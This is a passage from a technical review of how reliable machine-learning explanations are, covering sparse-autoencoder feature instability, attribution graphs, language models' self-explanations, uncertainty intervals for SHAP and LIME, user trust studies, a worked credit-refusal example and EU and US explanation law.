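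Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. So a readable label doesn't mean that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a list of what the model really uses.

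In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 seeds on GPT-2 and with several newer types of autoencoder. Their matching rule was looser because it compared only the outgoing directions. Their main type was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active. On average, a TopK feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other TopK runs.

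| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation in activity explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| ReLU (the oldest type) | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |

The old ReLU type was more stable than the newer types but reconstructed the activity less well. Training TopK for longer made its features more stable at first, but about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

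Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable features. The unstable features of different runs also covered nearly the same region of the activation space. Two autoencoders may describe one region with different sets of directions, just as a place on a map can be described by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. These results are reassuring for someone who uses the whole set of features, but less so for an auditor who relies on a single labelled feature.

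Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was close to that of the full version, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

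Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps on randomized models. Automatic labelling could still give the features high scores, but hardly any of them reappeared with a new seed.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use the model's own neurons, which need no second training run. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that MLP neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features can, and that about 100 of them are enough to control behaviour on a standard test of verb agreement.

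### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Attribution graphs combine circuits with learned features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, then replaced the MLPs with it. With 10 million learned features, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

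To match the original model more closely, researchers build a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the error terms, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct. The same is true of KernelSHAP, whose attributions always add up to the right total.

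The graph shows how active features, words in the prompt and error terms influence each other and the output. The error terms have no explanation and no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Two scores measure how much the error terms matter.

- The completeness score is the share of influence on each node that comes from something other than an error term, averaged over the nodes by importance. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of an additive attribution.)
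- The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error term.

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score means that, on average, 39 percent of the influence on the output traces back to something unexplained. Small gaps compound along a path, so if a fifth of the influence at each step comes from error terms, 64 percent is still explained after two steps and 41 percent after four. This probably explains why transcoders confined to single layers, which produce longer paths, had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

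Scores from 2026 are somewhat higher but still below 1. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.902 and 0.617. The models, prompts and numbers of active features differ, so these figures don't show whether one method improves on another. Using all of a model's neurons would give a replacement score of 1, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out, but the graph would be far too large to read.

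The graphs people see explain less than these scores suggest, because the researchers remove minor nodes to make the graphs legible. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The paper's simplified diagrams show only selected parts, and the researchers chose not to score them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits built from autoencoder features in which the part that researchers interpreted reproduced only 0.21 of the model's behaviour. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

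Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation that the error terms don't measure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that step worked through attention. Researchers have since extended the method to attention. In another case, a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, error terms covered nearly all the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

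### Checking a graph by intervention

The developers respond to doubts about their graphs mainly by testing them on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the developers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

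Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one feature off. Predictions were fairly good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over later layers. The tests in the case studies could also have been stricter, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers in which it was largest. They conclude that their accounts may be accurate at a very coarse level. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the work.

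An intervention can show that a feature has an effect, but a person still has to interpret the feature. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features by looking only at examples. They labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Labels for features about refusing requests are harder to check.

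### Models explaining their own answers

A language model can also explain its own answer in writing, which requires no access to its internals. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used language models to classify financial data and compared SHAP values with the models' own accounts of how each feature affected the result. For Gemma-2-9B, the two agreed on the direction of the effect 50.0 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and 57.2 percent when the model also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that the accounts reflect what the feature names usually imply. SHAP can be misleading too, so disagreement alone doesn't prove the written account wrong.

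Behavioural tests don't rely on SHAP, and their results are better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models how to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited input. Each doubling of model size raised the share of edits that worked by 12 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether reading a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The study found no clear advantage for larger proprietary models over smaller ones, so the benefit of size may level off.

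A model's explanation can still be inconsistent with its behavior. In one traffic dilemma, a model swerved after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, which contradicted its explanation of its original choice. Even an explanation that helps predict a model's answers may not describe how the model computed them. If a model usually gives sensible answers, a sensible reason can help predict them regardless of how the model computes them.

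### Turning a SHAP table into prose

When a language model describes another model's feature attributions in prose, anyone can check the text against the table of attributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) did this for several language models and datasets. Two small models correctly stated whether a feature counted for or against the person only 71 to 76 percent of the time, while larger, more expensive models did much better. In 86 percent of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

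The models had the most trouble with the German Credit dataset, where having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history can each count in an applicant's favour. The models tended to describe these features as drawbacks, which is how most readers would expect them to count. A refused applicant could therefore be told to open a checking account when the lack of one had helped her, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the advice sounds sensible.

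Narratives from *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, scored 0.79 for helping readers make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP output alone. The factors they mentioned carried 94 percent of the total SHAP weight. But a narrative can mention every important factor and still misstate whether one raised or lowered the prediction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks for this with a second model that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. This check can't detect when the table itself is unreliable.

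### Longer explanations and confident readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how written explanations affect people's confidence in an answer. They showed 301 people in the United States questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and the others were trivia. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the academic questions, so they had to rely on the model's text.

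People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who had learned from ordinary use that such models are mostly right would be too confident on this set.

A second experiment avoids that problem by varying the explanations, which came in three lengths and expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. These variations don't isolate the effect of fluent writing.

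The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long since surpassed. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't make readers better at spotting the remaining ones. The 2026 experiments on written explanations described earlier suggest the same.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A language model assigns a probability to its answer, which users normally don't see. When the opening words of the explanation matched that probability, expressing doubt when it was low, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can use this wording to judge how far to trust the answer, but not to judge whether the reasons that follow are the ones that produced it.

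## Trials of remedies and the practice of evaluating explanations

Most proposed remedies deal with estimation error. They don't help a lender that compares its applicants with the wrong background rows, and they don't stop the reasons from changing when a model is retrained.

### Error bars for sampled attributions

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) added error bars to LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods fit a linear formula to the black box's outputs, and the formula never fits perfectly. The new versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the misses as random noise:

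$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ is a variation of the input (or a coalition), $\phi$ holds the attributions, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives to $z$. A Bayesian calculation turns this into a probability distribution for each attribution. The distribution is centred on the usual LIME or KernelSHAP estimate. It widens as the misses get larger and narrows as the software tries more variations. The error bar covers 95 percent of the distribution.

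The same calculation predicts how many variations an explanation needs. For an error bar that reaches a distance $w$ to either side of the estimate, the total is about

$$n=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(w/1.96)^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared miss in a short trial run and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. With $s^2=0.04$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$, an error bar of ±0.05 takes about 490 variations and one of ±0.025 takes about 1,970. In tests on pictures of the digit 4, the number needed for the same precision differed from picture to picture by a factor of 25 or more, so a fixed default will waste effort on some inputs and fall short on others.

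Slack and colleagues checked the error bars by comparing runs of 100 variations with runs of 10,000. Depending on the data, BayesLIME's 95 percent intervals contained the value from the longer run 91 to 97 percent of the time, and BayesSHAP's contained it 88 to 98 percent of the time. On the German Credit dataset, BayesSHAP's intervals missed that value about twice as often as they should have.

Treating the misses as noise is a simplification, since a black box usually returns the same output for the same input. For the model that gives 10 points only for a steady income and a clean record together, the exact attributions of 5 and 5 miss the value of each single-feature coalition by 5 points. BayesSHAP would count those misses as uncertainty and draw wide error bars, even if the software had evaluated all four coalitions and so had no sampling error.

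The long runs in the check used the same settings as the short ones, so the check covers only sampling error. In the earlier example of a straight-line model with a slope of 10, LIME gave a coefficient of −1.1 when the kernel width was 0.5. With enough variations, BayesLIME would give that wrong coefficient a narrow error bar.

### Error bars for other kinds of uncertainty

Three newer methods compute intervals for different sources of uncertainty. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an attribution would change if the training data had contained a few more people. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts the share of its training rows that belong to the class in question. If 10 of 30 rows do, the leaf predicts 33.3 percent. One more row of unknown class could lower that to 10/31 (32.3 percent) or raise it to 11/31 (35.5 percent). Each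 SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so the software can calculate the lowest and highest attribution that a given number of extra rows could produce.

They applied this with two extra rows to a tree that predicts diabetes. For one patient, the attribution to blood glucose had a size of 0.137 (range 0.133 to 0.141), the attribution to body mass index 0.130 (range 0.122 to 0.135), and the attribution to age 0.059. The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so a doctor could say that these two features mattered most but should not rank them. This rule is cautious, because the extremes of the two ranges may require the extra rows to fall in different leaves and so may never occur together.

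The intervals keep the tree's structure and the background fixed. Zhu and colleagues compared them with the spread of attributions over 100 models retrained on resampled data. For random forests, features with wider intervals also varied more under retraining, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. For single trees, whose structure can change a lot when the data change, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. A rank correlation can't show whether the intervals are wide enough.

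Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for the average absolute SHAP value, which most importance rankings are based on. They define this value by the true relation between the features and the outcome in the population. Substituting a fitted model for that unknown relation introduces a bias that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for, so their method adds terms to cancel it. The method also has to smooth the absolute value function near zero, where it has a kink.

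These intervals suit a researcher who wants to know what predicts an illness, but they can mislead someone auditing a particular model. In the earlier example, a repayment score was the sum of income and credit limit, and an equally good model simply doubled income. If both features are normally distributed, the true average absolute SHAP value is 0.80 for each, but the income-only model's values are 1.60 for income and 0 for credit limit. An interval around 0.80 would correctly describe how each feature relates to the repayment score, but not how this model uses it.

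The marginal rule creates mixed people, with some features from one person and the rest from another. The mathematics also requires that such people are not too rare in the real data. For two normally distributed features, this condition fails once their correlation reaches 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. It would therefore exclude the income example, where the correlation was 0.98. Real features have limited ranges, so the condition can still hold formally, but strongly correlated features remain difficult.

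Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, use a simpler method. They pick the features with the highest average absolute SHAP values, fit a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features, and report the coefficients with confidence intervals. They also report how well the regression fits and how much its coefficients change when they resample the people. The sign of each coefficient shows whether the feature tends to raise or lower predictions, which the SHAP ranking doesn't show. But a feature that raises predictions at both extremes may rank first and still have a coefficient of zero. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the choice of features, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

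| Method | What the interval allows for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | Sampling of variations or coalitions | Background, kernel width, retraining |
| Intervals for trees | A few extra training rows in the leaves | Background, changes in tree structure |
| Intervals for average absolute SHAP | Limited data on people and outcomes | The deployed model, the choice of marginal rule |
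| ϕ-Table | Which people the analyst explains | Choice of features, background, retraining |

None of the intervals accounts for the choice of background. Attributions computed against different backgrounds answer different questions, so an analyst who can't decide between two backgrounds should report both results and label each with its background, because a single interval covering both wouldn't describe either result.

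### Making the estimates steadier

Another approach is to remove the randomness. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) traced much of KernelSHAP's instability to how it chooses which coalitions to evaluate. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP evaluates all 240 in the first two layers and draws the other 960 at random from the rest. Their version, ST-SHAP, also evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random. With a budget of exactly 240 or 1,150, it draws none at random and always selects the same features.

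The version that needs the fewest model runs uses layer 1 alone, which takes 30 runs for 15 features and a single background row. It averages what each feature adds when it joins first and when it joins last, then divides any remaining difference equally among all features so that the attributions sum to the correct total. That last step can credit features the model ignores. Suppose a model gives 10 points only if an applicant has a steady income, a clean record and some savings, and ignores a fourth feature, her postcode. The background is a single person who meets none of the three conditions.

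| Feature | Joins first | Joins last | Average | Layer-1 attribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Record | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Savings | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |

The averages add up to 15, which is 5 too high, so each feature loses 1.25. The result is perfectly stable and passes the additivity check, but the applicant would conclude from it that her postcode counted against her.

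On real data, the accuracy of layer-1 scores depended on the model. They were nearly identical to exact SHAP values on the Boston housing data, but for a random forest trained on credit card defaults, they explained on average only 2 percent of the variation in the exact values. The rank correlation for that forest was 0.64, which means that about 18 percent of feature pairs were in the opposite order, although Kelodjou and colleagues describe the feature rankings as almost the same. This result is based on ten people, so another ten might give a better or worse figure.

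They also report that ST-SHAP describes the black box about as well as KernelSHAP does. However, they scored each method on the same coalitions they had used to fit it, so a method fitted only on layer 1 was also tested only on layer 1. Removing the random draws replaces noise that varies between runs with a fixed error, which rerunning the software can't reveal. A lender that uses ST-SHAP should compare a sample of its explanations with ones computed from many more coalitions.

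LIME users face a similar trade-off. In 2022, Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices, one for how consistently repeated runs select the same features and one for how closely the coefficients agree. Widening the kernel generally improves both, but it also compares the applicant with less similar people, so part of the gain in stability comes from describing the model's behavior across a broader group. BayesLIME can reduce the noise without changing the kernel by sampling new variations where the current fit is least certain. On photographs of bulldogs, its estimate of the fit settled after about 200 model runs, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

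### Showing the uncertainty to users

Few experiments have tested whether people trust explanations more appropriately when they can see how uncertain those explanations are. The most direct is *Show or Suppress?* by Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), which analysed results from 131 online participants who rated wines with a model's help. Some of the chemical measurements were noisy, and the researchers calculated how far the noise could move each attribution. Showing this range beside each attribution's bar slowed people from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine, but did not significantly change their trust, confidence or decision quality.

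A second design shifted credit away from the noisy measurements and let people compare the result with the original chart. It raised trust and the number of correct decisions. The model was accurate throughout, so the experiment can't show whether this extra trust would have persisted if the model had made a wrong prediction. The altered chart is also less faithful to the model, since it plays down measurements the model used.

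Interviews before the main experiment suggest why error bars may not make people more careful. One participant thought low "vinegar taint" should improve a wine's score, but the chart gave it −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took the range to mean that she could count the effect as positive, and raised her estimate by a full point. After seeing the separate ranges, another participant felt that the model had become less certain, although its overall uncertainty had not changed.

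Verbal warnings have a mixed record. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to a model that detects skin cancer. Each person then judged 15 cases using a melanoma score, a reliability score and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. One introduction warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change both the prediction and the heatmap. This warning was the only part of the introductions that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the model's performance. But the set of cases people saw mattered substantially more than the introduction, and participants did not get steadily better at judging the model as they went.

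In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts judged whether they trusted a black box that used race and gender. Those who saw explanations that left out both features tended to trust it, despite a clear warning that the explanations were not causal. The warning was accurate, but it gave the experts no reason to suspect that the explanations omitted features the black box used.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values that would have changed the decision, instead of a single value. People followed the model more with these explanations than with none, but not when the researchers hid key features from them. Following a model more is an improvement only if people follow its correct predictions.

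There is even less evidence on conflicting explanations, because Okeson and colleagues did not test whether seeing several rankings improved people's understanding. None of these experiments showed people SHAP charts with sampling error bars alongside a mix of right and wrong predictions and counted how often they followed each kind. For now, the reason to print error bars is honesty, since nobody has shown that they reduce overtrust.

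### How often researchers test explanations

In 2023, Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers from major conferences that introduced explanation methods. One in three supported its method only with examples chosen by the authors, and one in five tested it on users. In 2025, Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability, of which 128, or 0.7 percent, included a study with people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first review covered only papers that introduced methods, while many of the 18,254 papers presumably apply an existing method to a problem in medicine or engineering and do not set out to test explanations. Even so, many of them present a SHAP chart as evidence about a model, and their readers have no more reason than other readers to trust the chart without testing.

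Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for such papers in July 2026 and filled it in for an illustrative credit model.

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | 14 columns |
| 3 | Background or baseline | 1,000 training rows |
| 4 | How the method treats absent features | Marginal rule |
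| 5 | Path or selection of coalitions | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6 | Mathematical properties that hold | Additivity and six others |
| 7 | Approximation error, samples and seeds | No sampling error |
| 8 | Result of a randomisation test | Passed |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

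The whole report fits in a paragraph, so it is reasonable to ask for one. The example also shows that it is easy to complete the form and still miss something. If the 1,000 rows are a random sample from a larger training set, the entry "no sampling error" is wrong. The example also gives no measure of stability, although item 9 calls for at least one. The checklist doesn't cover what happens after retraining or whether users understood the chart. It is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and items on both would be natural additions.

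### One refusal from question to letter

A lender can go beyond using a form and test an explanation before sending it. The earlier applicant's risk score consists of 6 points for debt and 4 for late payments, and the cut-off is 7. For simplicity, suppose that each of her two late payments adds 2 points and every $2,000 of debt adds 1, so she owes $12,000.

1. **State the question.** She wants to know why the lender refused her instead of accepting her. The output to explain is the score in points, and the comparison is with people who were only just accepted.
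2. **Fix the background.** The lender picks 100 borrowers with a score of exactly 7 and saves the file. On average they have 5 points for debt and 2 for late payments, so debt gets an attribution of 1 and late payments get 2.
3. **Rerun with new rows.** Suppose that debt points among these borrowers have a standard deviation of 2. Every drawn row adds up to 7, so an error that raises one attribution lowers the other, and the gap of 1 between them has a standard deviation of 0.4. A new draw would reverse the order less than 1 percent of the time. With only 25 rows it would do so about 11 percent of the time, and the lender should then draw more rows or report a tie.
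4. **Retrain the model.** The lender trains 20 versions with new seeds and chooses the background by the same rule each time. Suppose debt ranks first in four of them. The letter should still name late payments, because the deployed model made the decision, but the lender now knows that the order depends partly on chance in training. If that is unacceptable, it can base decisions on an average of the models.
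5. **Query the model directly.** Without the late payments her score would be 6, and the lender would accept her. She can't undo them. If she paid off $6,000 of debt, her score would be 7 and the lender would also accept her. The attribution of 1 for debt gave no hint of this, because it compares her with people who have almost as much debt as she does.
6. **Test the letter on users.** In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), people chose which of four descriptions correctly explained the percentages in a medical explanation. A lender could do the same with its letter. If 40 people each guessed among four options, 16 or more would be right only about 3 percent of the time. That is a low bar, and a letter that 24 of 40 readers misunderstand still needs rewriting.

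The fifth step changes the advice in the letter. The applicant needs to know that late payments are the main reason for the refusal, but that paying off debt is the way to get accepted. The first three steps and the queries are easy enough to repeat for every refusal. Retraining and the user test are necessary only once for each version of the model or the letter.

This example is easier than most because the score is a plain sum and sampling coalitions adds no error. For a neural network, the lender would also have to redraw the coalitions in step 3. If staff will use the explanations to review decisions, step 6 should include wrong predictions and some charts with shuffled numbers. If reviewers accept the shuffled charts as readily as the real ones, their confidence doesn't come from the attributions.

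Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order of checks when two methods disagree. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their backgrounds and rules for absent features, and then measures each method's error against a run with a larger budget. The methods really disagree only if a difference remains after these checks.

### Using a model that people can read

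Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions shouldn't need explanations of black-box models. The paper recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points tables. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For tables of meaningful features, the black box often predicts no better than a readable model.

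Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS. A list of three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check each of these facts. Rudin also uses model multiplicity to argue for simple models, because if many different models are equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple.

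The argument that every explanation must be wrong is stronger against LIME than against SHAP. LIME approximates the black box with a simple model, which makes mistakes. An exact Shapley value measures something narrower and can be entirely correct, though people may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Each lender can settle the argument about accuracy by training both kinds of model on its own data. That argument is weaker for photographs and text, where single pixels and words mean little by themselves, and it doesn't help a lender that has to buy its scores from a company that keeps the formula secret.

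Experiments with readable models only partly support Rudin. Readable charts helped data scientists in one study by Kaur and colleagues but not in another. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing every coefficient made people worse at correcting an obvious mistake. Model multiplicity affects readable models too, so two equally accurate points tables can give an applicant different reasons.

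A points table removes estimation error and the need to trust an explainer, but the lender still has to choose a comparison. The score in the worked example is already a points table, and the main reason for a refusal still depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. For decisions about credit or bail, it makes sense to try a readable model first and accept a black box only if there is evidence of a real gain in accuracy.

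### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. That would be closer to querying the model directly than to giving a feature attribution.

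Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, contribute to a decision that seriously affects someone. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The words "actually applied" in the court's judgment rule out an invented account, but neither the judgment nor Article 86 limits estimation error or requires repeated runs or checking a post hoc explanation against the model. The AI Act's article on accuracy covers the system's performance, not its explanations.

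In the United States, the most specific federal duty concerns credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. Under its official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this to complex algorithms in a 2022 circular, noting that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. The circular is guidance, however, and it didn't define what would count as validation.

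The commentary to Regulation B addresses the choice of background, although it doesn't use the term. To find the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score, a lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. For the applicant in the worked example, the first comparison points to late payments and the second could point to debt, and either answer would satisfy the commentary.
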